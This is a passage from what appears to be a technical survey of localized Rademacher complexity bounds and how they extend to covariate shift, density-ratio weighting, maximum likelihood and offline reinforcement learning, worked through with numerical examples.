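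Since T(f) > 4ᵏ⁻¹r, we have 4ᵏ < 4T(f)/r, and 4ᵏV is at most T(f)/(BK). By the assumption T(f) ≤ B·E_P[f], this is at most E_P[f]/K. Moving that term to the left-hand side gives the factor K/(K − 1) in the theorem. For functions in shell 0, which the proof did not rescale, the extra term is r/(4BK).

The constant 704 comes from solving for r with α = 1/10. Squaring the complexity term gives 484K r*/B, and multiplying that term by the deviation term adds 220K r*/B. The range term is about 21(b − a)x/n, but the printed theorem has 11 instead of 21 because the last line of the proof drops a factor of 2.

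The proof of the star-hull version divides f by T(f)/r whenever T(f) exceeds r, so it needs no shells. Every rescaled function lies in the part of the star-hull with T ≤ r, whose complexity is at most ψ(r)/B. This removes the sum over shells and the factor of 4 between their edges, which is why the constant falls from 704 to a single digit.

The same outline applies far beyond this theorem. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, organizes many convergence proofs into three steps: an inequality that holds because ERM minimizes the empirical risk, a local concentration bound, and a fixed-point argument. *AI4SLT* (2026) uses a concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables to formalize localized theory in Lean, going beyond the global bound that Sonoda and colleagues verified.

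### From losses to predictions

The contraction principle, which was used earlier to bound the complexity of the excess losses by that of the predictions, is due to Ledoux and Talagrand. In its basic form, if |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ |s − t| for all s and t, then applying φ to every function in a class cannot increase the class's Rademacher complexity.

The proof removes φ from one example at a time. With every sign except σ₁ fixed, averaging over σ₁ = 1 and σ₁ = −1 gives half the supremum, over pairs f and f′, of φ(f(z₁)) − φ(f′(z₁)) plus terms from the other examples. The difference in φ is at most |f(z₁) − f′(z₁)|. Swapping f and f′ leaves the other terms unchanged, so the supremum is the same without the absolute value. The resulting bound is the original expression with φ removed from the first example.

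A loss depends on the label, so φ has to vary between examples. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) uses a version that allows this, provided φᵢ(0) = 0 for every i. Excess losses satisfy this condition when φᵢ acts on the difference h(xᵢ) − h_P(xᵢ), because the excess loss is zero when the two predictions agree. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, this gives the factor L used earlier.

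Contraction discards information about the noise. For squared loss, the excess loss is

g_h = (h − h_P)(h + h_P − y − y),

and contraction replaces the second factor with its largest possible value, 4. Near h_P that factor is about 2(h_P − y). If all labels lie within 0.1 of the best prediction, it is only about 0.2. The bound on the excess risk grows with the square of this factor, so it can be 400 times too large.

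### Bounds computed from the sample

The bound in Theorem 3.3 depends on P in ways the learner cannot observe. The complexity is an average over samples, the ball uses distances under P, and its centre is the unknown h_P. Bartlett and colleagues replace each of these with a quantity computed from the data.

The *empirical Rademacher complexity* averages over the random signs but keeps the sample fixed. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, its expectation over samples is at most (b − a)x/n plus twice the empirical complexity.

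Corollary 2.2 replaces the ball. For functions with values in [−1, 1], suppose that

r ≥ 10 Rad_n({f ∈ F : E_P[f²] ≤ r}) + 11x/n.

Then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, every f with E_P[f²] ≤ r has a sample mean square of at most 2r. The proof applies Theorem 2.1 to the squares f², whose variance is at most r, and uses contraction to return from f² to f. Lemma 3.6 gives the reverse inclusion for the star-hull, with 20 and 26 in place of 10 and 11. So above a radius of the order of the fixed point, mean squared distances on the sample and under P agree to within a factor of 2.

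These results lead to Theorem 4.1. Suppose that E_P[f²] ≤ B·E_P[f] for every f. Let c₁ be 20 or 2B, whichever is larger, and let ψ̂(r) be a sub-root function that is at least

c₁ × (empirical complexity of the star-hull functions with sample mean square ≤ 2r) + (c₁ + 11)x/n.

The star-hull form of Theorem 3.3 holds with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ˣ when the fixed point r̂* of ψ̂ replaces r*. Theorem 4.2 shows that computing the fixed point from the data does not change the rate. With high probability, r̂* is at most 9(1 + c₁)² times r* (3,969 times for B ≤ 10), unless r* is smaller than a multiple of x/n.

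Theorem 5.4, which applies to ERM over a convex class, also centres the ball at ĥ instead of h_P. The localized bound already places ĥ near h_P, so a large enough ball around ĥ contains the required ball around h_P. The larger ball must extend to a mean squared distance of more than 2,824r from ĥ. In the running example, it covers so much of the class that the theorem bounds the excess risk by about 2,000, although the excess risk cannot exceed 4. The theorem gives the right rate from data alone, but its bound is too large to be useful at n = 100,000.

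For linear predictors, standardizing the features on the sample and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds the empirical complexity by √(dr/n) for every sample, whatever P is. For classification, Bartlett and colleagues bound the local complexity by repeatedly minimizing a weighted count of errors on randomly perturbed labels, so any algorithm that can minimize weighted classification error can compute the bound.

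### Iterating to the fixed point

Bartlett and colleagues also use the iteration from the shrinking-ball argument to compute the fixed point of a known function. Because this is an ordinary numerical computation, extra steps here do not reduce the confidence of the bound.

By Lemma 6.1, the square-root reduction at each step means that the radius r_N after N steps from any r₀ ≥ r* satisfies

r_N ≤ (r₀/r*)^(1/2ᴺ) · r*.

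For ψ(r) = √(0.0001r), the inequality is an equality. The table extends the earlier sequence from r₀ = 1 and adds the ratio of each radius to r*:

| Steps | Radius | Ratio to r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.00032 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.00018 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.00013 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.00011 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |

A poor starting point adds few steps. Starting from r₀ = 10,000 instead of 1 adds only one, because it doubles the logarithm of the initial ratio and each step halves it. The iteration converges even faster for functions that grow more slowly than √r.

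### Unbounded losses

The proof uses boundedness twice. Talagrand's inequality contains the range b − a, and contraction needs a Lipschitz loss. The squared loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded interval. The theorem therefore does not cover regression with Gaussian noise.

Adamczak's inequality addresses the range. Its assumption concerns the *envelope*, the largest absolute value that any function in the class takes on an example. For some s between 0 and 1, the probability that the envelope exceeds t must fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/M)ˢ), up to a constant factor. The case s = 1 allows exponential tails, and smaller values of s allow heavier ones. Let Z be the largest absolute value of Σ f(zᵢ) over a class of functions with mean zero and variance at most r. For any η and κ between 0 and 1,

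Pr(Z ≥ (1 + η)E[Z] + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(1 + κ)nr)) + 3 exp(−(t/(C·M_n))ˢ),

where M_n measures the size of the largest envelope value in the sample and C depends only on s, η and κ.

The variance term has the same form as for bounded functions, but M_n replaces the range. M_n is at most of order M(log n)^(1/s). For s = 1 and n = 100,000, log n is about 11.5, so the range term is larger than in the bounded case but still of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors. Adamczak's proof truncates the functions at eight times the expected value of the largest envelope in the sample. It then applies Klein and Rio's inequality to the bounded part and separate moment bounds to the rest.

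Truncation does not make the squared loss Lipschitz, so truncation alone is most useful for losses that are already Lipschitz. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) is a recent example, with Gaussian inputs and the 1-Lipschitz logistic loss. Its proof truncates the excess losses, applies contraction once to remove the truncation and again to remove the loss, and bounds the tail separately.

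### The small-ball method

Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, gives up both contraction and two-sided concentration for squared loss on a convex class. Write ξ = h_P(x) − y for the noise. The average excess loss of h on the sample is then

(1/n) Σ (h − h_P)²(xᵢ) + (2/n) Σ ξᵢ(h − h_P)(xᵢ).

ERM cannot return h if this sum is positive, so it is enough to show that, for every h far from h_P, the quadratic term is large and the noise term is small in comparison.

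The quadratic term needs only a lower bound, and lower bounds still hold under heavy tails. Mendelson gives the example of a variable Z with |Z| = 2√n with probability 1/n² and |Z| = 1 otherwise. For n = 100, the mean of Z² is 1.04. About 1% of samples of 100 draws contain a draw with |Z| = 20, which raises the sample average of Z² to about 5. An upper bound near the mean therefore fails about 1% of the time, but the sample average is always at least 1.

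The method needs a *small-ball condition*: there are constants u > 0 and p > 0 such that, for all h and h′ in H,

|h(x) − h′(x)| ≥ u √(E_P[(h − h′)²]) with probability at least p under P.

The condition means that the distance between two hypotheses cannot come entirely from very rare inputs. Among n examples, the hypotheses differ by at least u times that distance on about pn of them, which gives a lower bound on the quadratic term. The condition holds with u = 1/2 and p = 9/(16κ⁴) if E_P[(h − h′)⁴] is at most κ⁴ times the square of E_P[(h − h′)²].

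Two radii, s₁ and s₂, replace the single fixed point. The variable s is a distance, so s² corresponds to r. The radius s₁ is the smallest s at which the complexity of the ball around h_P is at most a constant times s. Beyond this distance, h and h_P reliably differ detectably on the sample. The radius s₂ is defined similarly, but each random sign is multiplied by the noise ξᵢ, and the supremum over the ball must be at most a constant times s² with probability at least 1 − δ/4. The constants in both definitions depend on u and p. Mendelson's Theorem 3.1 then bounds the distance between ĥ and h_P by 2 max(s₁, s₂), with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−np²/2).

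For linear regression, the complexity of the ball is at most s√(d/n). Once n is a large enough multiple of d, this bound is below the required multiple of s for every s, so s₁ = 0. If the noise is independent of the inputs and has variance σ², the noise term is of order σs√(d/n), so s₂² is of order σ²d/n. With σ = 0.1, σ²d/n is 0.000001 in the running example, whereas the contraction argument gives 0.0001 at any noise level.

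Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, note that ERM cannot combine high accuracy with high confidence when the data are heavy-tailed, because a few extreme labels can change which hypothesis minimizes the average loss. They instead compare hypotheses by the medians of averages over separate blocks of the data.

### Offset Rademacher complexity

Localization can also enter through a penalty, with no ball to choose. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, define the offset Rademacher complexity of a class G as the expected value of

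sup_{g∈G} (1/n) Σ {σᵢg(xᵢ) − c·g(xᵢ)²},

where c > 0. A function of size s can match the random signs by about s/√n, but the penalty costs it cs². The difference is largest when s is of order 1/√n, and its value there is of order 1/n. Large functions remain in the class but do not determine the supremum.

For linear functions, the supremum can be computed exactly. If the sample determines all d weights, the average of the supremum over the signs is d/(4cn), even though the weights are unrestricted. This is the fast rate, obtained without solving a fixed-point equation.

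The penalty comes from a property of ERM. On a convex class with squared loss, the empirical risk of any h exceeds that of ĥ by at least the average of (h − ĥ)² over the sample. The proof is the convexity argument behind the variance condition, applied to the sample instead of P. The inequality can fail for non-convex classes, so Liang and colleagues use the *star estimator*, which Audibert introduced. This estimator runs ERM, then runs it again over all line segments joining the first result to other members of the class. The inequality then holds with the average multiplied by 1/18.

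In the earlier example with constant predictors 1 and −1 and nearly balanced labels, each predictor has a risk of about 2 under squared loss, and ERM's excess risk converges at the slow rate. The star estimator can predict any constant between them, so it predicts the average label, which is close to 0, and has a risk of about 1. Its excess risk relative to the original class is therefore negative.

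Liang and colleagues bound the expected excess risk for bounded functions and labels without assuming convexity or a variance condition. Their high-probability bound also covers unbounded functions. It requires limits on fourth moments and a *lower isometry* condition, under which the sample mean square of every function is at least a fixed fraction, close to 1, of its true mean square. This condition is stronger than the small-ball condition, which allows the fraction to be small.

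Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, prove a high-probability version in which the confidence term grows only like log(1/δ). They replace Talagrand's inequality with a concentration bound for the penalized process, whose negative quadratic terms automatically control its variance. They also replace the variance condition with an *offset condition* on the estimator, a geometric inequality of the kind just described. They show that their offset complexity is never larger than the classical local complexity, up to constants.

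### What distribution shift does to these tools

All these inequalities compare averages over the training sample with expectations under P. The r in Talagrand's inequality is a variance under P, and the empirical balls approximate balls under P. More training data improves this approximation but gives no information about Q.

The small-ball condition also refers to P. In the earlier example with inputs of types A and B, type B makes up 5% of training inputs and half of test inputs. If two hypotheses differ only on type B, they can satisfy the condition with p at most 0.05. With p = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the failure term exp(−np²/2) is 0.29. If half the training inputs were of type B, p could be 0.5 and the term would be negligible.

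Since E_P[wf] = E_Q[f], applying the inequalities to the products wf bounds expectations under Q. The weights can enlarge both quantities in Talagrand's inequality, increasing the range by a factor of up to W and making E_P[(wf)²] as large as W·E_Q[f²]. Bousquet's version is still used for such problems, for example in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If w is unbounded, Bousquet's inequality no longer applies directly, but Adamczak's does when the tails of the weighted losses fall fast enough.

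## Converting a training-distribution bound into a test-distribution bound

The simplest way to use a localized bound under covariate shift is to run ERM on the training data as usual and bound its test excess risk by a multiple of its training excess risk. This requires no data from Q. In well-specified regression the multiple is at most W, so the test excess risk still falls at the fast rate.

### Multiplying by the density ratio

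Let f*(x) be the mean label at input x. If the class contains f* and the loss is squared, the excess risk of h under either distribution is its mean squared distance from f*. Hence

R_Q(h) − R_Q(f*) = E_P[w(h − f*)²] ≤ W·E_P[(h − f*)²] = W (R_P(h) − R_P(f*)).

In the running example, multiplying by W raises the localized bound from 0.0001 to Wd/n = 0.001 and the global bound from 0.01 to 0.1. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) interpret the factor W as a reduction in effective sample size, where n examples from P are equivalent to n/W from Q, or 10,000 here. They note that no method improves on this dependence when only W is known about the shift.

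The inequality holds for any loss, not just squared loss, as long as f* is the best prediction at every input, because the excess loss averaged over the labels at that input is then never negative. In classification, this condition is met when the function class contains the Bayes classifier. Feng and Tian (2024) make the same point in *Lecture 3* for the negative log-likelihood, where the average excess loss at an input is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and therefore nonnegative.

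The test error reaches W times the training error only if all of the error falls on inputs with the largest density ratio. Take the earlier example with inputs of types A and B, but let the class predict each type separately and let the labels contain noise of variance σ². ERM then predicts the average label of each type, with a variance of about σ²/(0.95n) for A and σ²/(0.05n) for B. The excess risk is 2σ²/n under P and about 10.5σ²/n under Q, which is 5.3 times as large, although W = 10.

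### Ratios that depend on the class

W compares the probabilities of all events, including many that make no difference to any hypothesis in the class. A smaller factor compares only the squared distances that matter:

W_H = sup_{h∈H} E_Q[(h − f*)²] / E_P[(h − f*)²].

W_H is never larger than W and can replace it in the bound above. For linear functions, W_H can be finite even when W is infinite, for example when a feature takes only a few values in training but varies continuously in testing. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay et al., 2023) uses ratios of this kind for additive models.

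The localized bound places ĥ within mean squared distance r of f* under P, so the supremum of the ratio need only cover hypotheses in that ball. Suppose one hypothesis differs from f* by 1 on every input of type B and agrees with it on type A, while the others differ from f* only on type A. The supremum over the whole class is 10. But the first hypothesis is at mean squared distance 0.05 from f* under P, so when r is below 0.05 the ball excludes it and the supremum drops to 0.53.

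This restriction does not help when the class is convex. Moving h part of the way towards f* shrinks its squared distance to f* by the same factor under P and Q, so the ratio does not change. Every ratio that occurs in the class therefore also occurs in an arbitrarily small ball around f*. The class in the running example is convex, so any improvement there must come from elsewhere.

### Linear regression

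Let Σ_P and Σ_Q be the second-moment matrices of the features under the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. In the coordinates used throughout, Σ_P is the identity, and W_H is at most the largest mean square in any direction under Q. If nine of the ten directions keep a mean square of 1 under Q and the tenth has 10, then W_H is 10. Ordinary least squares has an excess risk of about 10σ²/n under P, so multiplying by W_H gives a bound of about 100σ²/n on its excess risk under Q.

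An exact calculation does better. As Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, recall, the least-squares weights have covariance σ²Σ̂_P⁻¹/n, where Σ̂_P is the sample version of Σ_P. Weighting the errors by Σ_Q gives an expected test excess risk of about

σ² tr(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q)/n.

In this example the trace is 9 + 10 = 19, compared with 10 when there is no shift. Least squares spreads its error evenly over the ten directions, and only the part in the tenth direction grows tenfold. With σ² = 1 and n = 100,000, the excess risk is about 0.00019. The calculation with W_H gives 0.001 because it allows for the whole error being in the tenth direction.

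If the inputs are Gaussian, the density ratio along the tenth direction is about 0.32·exp(0.45x²). This ratio grows without bound, from 18 at x = 3 to 24,000 at x = 5, so W is infinite, but the trace is still 19. Gaussian inputs also violate the localized theorem's boundedness assumption, but the least-squares formula does not need that assumption.

Lei and colleagues show that no estimator can lower the worst-case risk below the trace bound by more than a constant factor when Σ_Q and Σ̂_P have the same principal directions and the true weight vector may be long. An earlier lower bound used d times the smallest ratio of variances, which is 10 in this example, while the trace is 19.

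If the true weight vector has a known maximum length, one can improve on least squares by shrinking the estimated weights. Ridge regression, the usual method, shrinks them most in directions where the training inputs vary little. Lei and colleagues derive an estimator that instead shrinks them most where the test inputs vary little, because the resulting bias adds least to the test error there. It requires Σ_Q, which one can estimate from unlabelled test inputs alone. In their simulations with 2,000 training examples and 50 features, this estimator had a lower error than ridge regression.

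### When only the mean square of the density ratio is finite

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] measures the size of the shift on average, so it can be finite when W is not. Since w has mean 1 under P, E_P[w²] = 1 + χ². Let D = (h − f*)², which is at most 4 in the running example. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_Q[D] = E_P[wD] ≤ √(E_P[w²]·E_P[D²]) ≤ 2√((1 + χ²)·E_P[D]),

where the last step uses D² ≤ 4D. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound of this form.

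The training excess risk E_P[D] appears under a square root, which turns the fast rate d/n back into √(d/n). In the running example, 1 + χ² can be as large as 10, because E_P[w²] = E_Q[w] ≤ W. Without the factor of 2, the bound is then √(10 × 0.0001), or about 0.03, which is about 30 times the bound of 0.001 from multiplying by W. Localization still helps, since the same conversion applied to the global bound gives about 0.3.

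A better inequality would not recover it without further assumptions. Suppose h differs from f* by 2 on a set of inputs with probability 0.000025 under P and 0.015 under Q, and agrees with f* elsewhere. Its excess risk is 0.0001 under P and 0.06 under Q. If the density ratio is 600 on the set and constant outside it, 1 + χ² is about 10, and the bound above is 0.063, close to the actual excess risk under Q.

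Two kinds of further information can improve the rate. One is how often large density ratios occur. For any threshold t, inputs with w ≤ t contribute at most t·E_P[D] to the test excess risk, and the remaining inputs contribute at most 4 times their probability:

E_Q[D] ≤ t·E_P[D] + 4·Pr_Q(w > t).

Simchowitz and colleagues use this argument even when the ratio w is infinite at some points. For example, if P is uniform on 999 values and Q is uniform on those values and one more, w is infinite at the extra value, but that value adds at most 0.004 to the bound. If the probability that w > t falls like t⁻ᵃ, the best threshold gives a bound of order ε^(a/(1+a)), where ε is the training excess risk. A finite χ² guarantees a = 1, which again gives a bound of order √ε. Lighter tails mean a larger a, which brings the exponent closer to 1.

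The other is whether hypotheses can differ from f* mainly on rare inputs. Suppose that E_P[(h − f*)⁴] is at most κ⁴ times the square of E_P[(h − f*)²], as in the discussion of the small-ball method. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_Q[D] ≤ κ²√(1 + χ²)·E_P[D],

which preserves the fast rate. For linear functions of centred Gaussian inputs, κ⁴ = 3. Even so, χ² can be a poor measure for such functions. It is already infinite when the variance in one direction doubles, so it gives no bound at all for the example in which the trace is 19.

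### When the class does not contain the true function

If f* lies outside the class, the best hypotheses h_P and h_Q may differ. The test excess risk then has two parts:

R_Q(ĥ) − R_Q(h_Q) = [R_Q(ĥ) − R_Q(h_P)] + [R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q)].

The last bracket does not depend on the sample. It is the 0.20 that remained in the earlier example with constant predictions.

Lei and colleagues point out that when the true function is nonlinear, the best linear model depends on where the inputs lie. It can therefore differ between training and test even when the density ratio is small. For example, let f*(x) = x², with x uniform on [0, 2] under the training distribution P and on [1, 2] under the test distribution Q, so the density ratio is at most W = 2. The best line is 2x − 2/3 under P and 3x − 13/6 under Q. Using the line for P on test data gives an excess risk of 1/12, however large the training sample.

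The other bracket shrinks as n grows, but it can lose the fast rate. Expanding the square gives

R_Q(ĥ) − R_Q(h_P) = E_Q[(ĥ − h_P)²] + 2E_Q[(ĥ − h_P)(h_P − f*)].

The squared term is at most W times the training distance between ĥ and h_P, so it is of order Wd/n in the running example. The product term is linear in ĥ − h_P, so it can be of order √(Wd/n) when h_P has a substantial error. For a convex class, this term is never negative under P, but it can have either sign under Q. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a study of how to choose training examples for misspecified models, isolates the same kind of product and calls it error (de-)amplification.

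Amortila and colleagues study a case in which one might expect misspecification to be harmless. They assume that some hypothesis h̄ in the class is within ε of f* at every input, so its mean squared error is at most ε² under any distribution. ERM has a training error of at most ε² plus a statistical term, and multiplying by W gives a test error of order

Wε² + W log|H|/n

for a finite class with |H| members. The first term, which they call *misspecification amplification*, does not shrink with n.

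They prove that ERM can incur this error, using a class of only two predictors. For example, let W = 100 and ε = 0.05, and suppose all test inputs come from a region that contains 1% of training inputs. The predictor h̄ is off by 0.05 everywhere. Its competitor is off by slightly less than 0.5 in the region and exact elsewhere. Both have a squared training error of about 0.0025, but the competitor's is slightly lower, so with enough data ERM chooses it. Its squared test error is about 0.25, about a hundred times that of h̄.

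To avoid this, Amortila and colleagues propose *disagreement-based regression*, which compares two predictors only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It selects the h that minimizes

max_{g∈H} (1/n) Σ 1{|h(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} [(h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

In the example, setting τ = 3ε = 0.15 excludes from the comparison the 99% of training inputs on which the two predictors differ by only 0.05. The comparison still includes the region where the competitor makes its large errors, so it favors h̄.

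The method needs no information about Q, and its test error is at most 17ε² plus a term of order W log|H|/n. In the example, 17ε² is 0.043. Because of the constant 17, the guarantee improves on the worst case for ERM only when W exceeds 17. The method is not yet practical because its objective is neither smooth nor convex and appears hard to optimize. It also requires h̄ to be accurate at every input. If the best hypothesis is accurate only on average under P, no algorithm restricted to the class can avoid the amplification in general, because the class might contain only the bad competitor.

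### Maximum likelihood

For parametric models, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the trace formula beyond linear regression. *Maximum likelihood estimation* is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The *Fisher information* is the average matrix of second derivatives of this loss at the true parameter, and it measures how sharply the risk rises as the parameter moves away from the truth. Let I_P and I_Q be its values under the two input distributions. If the model is well-specified and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the test excess risk is at most

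c·tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)·log(d/δ)/n.

The inverse of I_P describes how precisely the training data determine each direction of the parameter, and I_Q describes how much an error in that direction raises the test loss. For linear regression with noise of variance 1, I_P = Σ_P and I_Q = Σ_Q. The theorem does not assume a bound on the density ratio. A lower bound shows that no algorithm, even one that knows Q, can improve on the trace by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case over true parameters in a small neighbourhood.

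Suppose training inputs in linear regression are standard Gaussian and the shift moves their mean by a vector α. The trace is d + ‖α‖². With d = 10 and a shift of length 3, it is again 19, so the error is 1.9 times as large as without the shift. Here 1 + χ² is e⁹, or about 8,100, and the conversion through χ² and fourth moments would multiply the error by at least the square root of this, about 90.

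The sample size the theorem requires depends on the model. For this linear regression, it is about 390, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For logistic regression with inputs on a sphere and a shift of length r perpendicular to the true parameter, the rate is similar, (d + r²)/n, but the required sample size is of order d⁴(1 + r⁶). With d = 10 and r = 3, that is about seven million, far more than the 100,000 in the running example. Ge and colleagues say this threshold may not be tight, because it comes from a general argument that covers many models.

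Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameter, while weighting each example by its density ratio leads to the right one. Their analysis of the weighted method requires a finite W, and for well-specified models its error bound is larger than that of ordinary maximum likelihood. The choice between the two therefore depends on how confident one is that the model is well-specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. The two-predictor example of Amortila and colleagues is a reason for caution, because an approximation error of 0.05 at every input led ERM to an error of 0.5 on every test input.

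### Offline reinforcement learning

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner must use a fixed record of past decisions to find a good *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state. The inputs are state-action pairs. A new policy visits these pairs with different frequencies from the policy that produced the data, so changing the policy causes a distribution shift.

*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) controls the shift with a *concentrability coefficient* C. The condition is that, at each of m steps, no policy visits any state–action pair with more than C times that pair's probability in the data. C therefore serves as W for all policies at once.

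The learner estimates a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state–action pair. Its *Bellman error* is the mean squared difference, under the data distribution, between the predicted value at one step and the expected reward plus the best predicted value at the next step. Duan and colleagues show that the policy that follows the estimated values falls short of the best possible total reward by at most

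2m√(C × Bellman error).

*Fitted Q-iteration* estimates the values backwards from the last step. At each step it runs a least-squares regression whose labels are the observed reward plus the best predicted value at the next step. Localization applies to each regression separately, provided the class is *complete*, meaning that for any function the learner might choose at the next step, the class at the current step contains a good approximation to the resulting regression function. This is a form of well-specification that must hold for many possible regression problems.

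For d-dimensional linear functions in an exactly complete class, ignoring factors of m, the global argument gives a Bellman error of order √(d/n) and the localized argument gives one of order d/n. With C = 10, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound on the lost reward falls from about 0.3 to about 0.03. The global bound reaches 0.03 only with a billion examples. The localized result, √(Cd/n), has a square root because the lost reward is an average error and the Bellman error is an average squared error, not because of the chi-squared conversion.

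If the class is complete only up to a mean squared error of ε, the localized bound on the Bellman error becomes ε + c√(εΔ) + cΔ, where Δ combines the fixed points and the confidence terms. Without any completeness assumption, Duan and colleagues prove that the excess Bellman error of any algorithm can be of order √S/n, where S is the number of states, even if the class has only two functions. This happens because the next state is random, and the variance of its predicted value increases the empirical squared error by an amount that differs between hypotheses. A simulator that draws two independent next states from the same state-action pair would let the learner estimate and subtract this variance. ERM then satisfies a global Rademacher bound without completeness.

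Later analyses use the same tools. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses local Rademacher complexity and its critical radius, and *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* bounds the local complexity by an entropy integral. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) applies ordinary Rademacher complexity to the part of the predictor specific to a new task. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies feedback on whole sequences of decisions. Its leading error term is of order m²√(C_π/n), where C_π measures how well the data cover the state–action pairs of a single policy π.

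The counterpart of class-dependent ratios here is the *Bellman transfer coefficient*, which compares squared Bellman errors under a policy and under the data. It is at most C and can be finite when C is not. But Amortila and colleagues find that assuming only a finite transfer coefficient gives a weaker guarantee when the class is misspecified by up to ε at every input. If C is finite, disagreement-based regression keeps the misspecification term in the lost reward at order ε, for a fixed discount on future rewards. If only the transfer coefficient is finite, earlier lower bounds imply that no algorithm can avoid multiplying ε by the square root of that coefficient.

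*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) weakens the coverage requirement further, using a variant of the transfer exponent. The variant compares the average difference in predicted reward under the new policy with the squared distance under the data, whereas the original uses the average squared difference under the new policy. Suppose each action is a point in space and earns a reward of 1 on one side of an unknown plane through the origin and 0 on the other. The data contain random points on one sphere around the origin, and the new policy chooses random points on a larger one. The spheres do not overlap, so C is infinite. But every plane through the origin cuts both spheres in half, so the learner knows that both policies earn 1/2 on average without having to find the plane.

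## Weighting training examples by the density ratio

When the best hypotheses under P and Q differ, unweighted ERM keeps a test error that no amount of training data removes. Importance weighting removes it by multiplying each training loss by the density ratio. The learner then chooses the hypothesis ĥ_w that minimizes

(1/n) Σ w(zᵢ) ℓ(h, zᵢ).

This average is an unbiased estimate of the test risk for any fixed hypothesis because E_P[w(z) ℓ(h, z)] = R_Q(h), so weighted ERM estimates h_Q whether or not the class contains the true function f*. The drawback is a larger variance. For now, suppose that the learner knows w exactly and that w is at most W.

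In the earlier example with constant predictions, type B has weight 10 and type A about 0.53. The weighted average label approaches 0.5, the best constant under Q, so the persistent excess risk of 0.20 disappears. The remaining random error is about 1.3/n, or 0.000013 with 100,000 examples. In the example of fitting a line to x², with training inputs on [0, 2] and test inputs on [1, 2], the weights are 2 on [1, 2] and 0 elsewhere. Weighting discards half the examples, and fitting the rest leads to the correct line, 3x − 13/6.

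### The localized bound for weighted losses

Let g_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h_Q, z) now be the excess loss relative to h_Q. We apply the localized bound in Theorem 3.3 of Bartlett and colleagues to the products w·g_h. The mean of w·g_h under P is the test excess risk of h, because E_P[w g_h] = E_Q[g_h]. The sample average of w·g_h at h = ĥ_w is at most zero, because ĥ_w minimizes the weighted empirical risk. We still need to check the theorem's variance condition.

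As before, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The constant B₀ again relates distance to excess risk, but now under Q:

E_Q[(h − h_Q)²] ≤ B₀ (R_Q(h) − R_Q(h_Q)).

The square of w·g_h contains two factors of w. One turns the expectation under P into an expectation under Q, and the other is at most W:

E_P[w²g_h²] = E_Q[w g_h²] ≤ W·E_Q[g_h²] ≤ W·B₀L² (R_Q(h) − R_Q(h_Q)).

The variance condition therefore still holds, with the constant B = B₀L² multiplied by W. Bounding both factors by W would have given W² and left an expectation under P, which the test excess risk does not control.

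The condition on B₀ involves only Q. The earlier convexity proof shows that it holds with B₀ = 1 for squared loss on a bounded convex class, even if f* lies outside the class. Weighted ERM therefore keeps its fast rate under misspecification, where unweighted ERM can lose it.

The complexity also grows with W. For linear predictors, choose coordinates in which E_Q[(h − h_Q)²] = ‖θ − θ_Q‖², where θ and θ_Q are the weight vectors of h and h_Q. Contraction removes the loss but keeps the density ratio, so the complexity of the products w·g_h is at most L times that of w(h − h_Q). Over a ball of squared radius s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the latter by √s times the average length of (1/n) Σ σᵢw(xᵢ)xᵢ. The mean square of that length is

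E_P[w²‖x‖²]/n = E_Q[w‖x‖²]/n ≤ Wd/n.

The local complexity is thus at most √(Wds/n), which equals s at s = Wd/n. With all constants included, every term of the localized bound is W times its value without shift. The global bound corresponds to s = 1 and is of order √(Wd/n). The table compares these bounds with those for unweighted ERM in the running example:

| Method | Global bound | Localized bound | Must the class contain f*? |
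|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted ERM | W√(d/n) = 0.1 | Wd/n = 0.001 | Yes |
| Weighted ERM | √(Wd/n) = 0.032 | Wd/n = 0.001 | No |

The global bound for weighted ERM needs a variance-based inequality such as Talagrand's to get a factor of √W in its confidence term. The bounded-differences inequality would give a factor of W.

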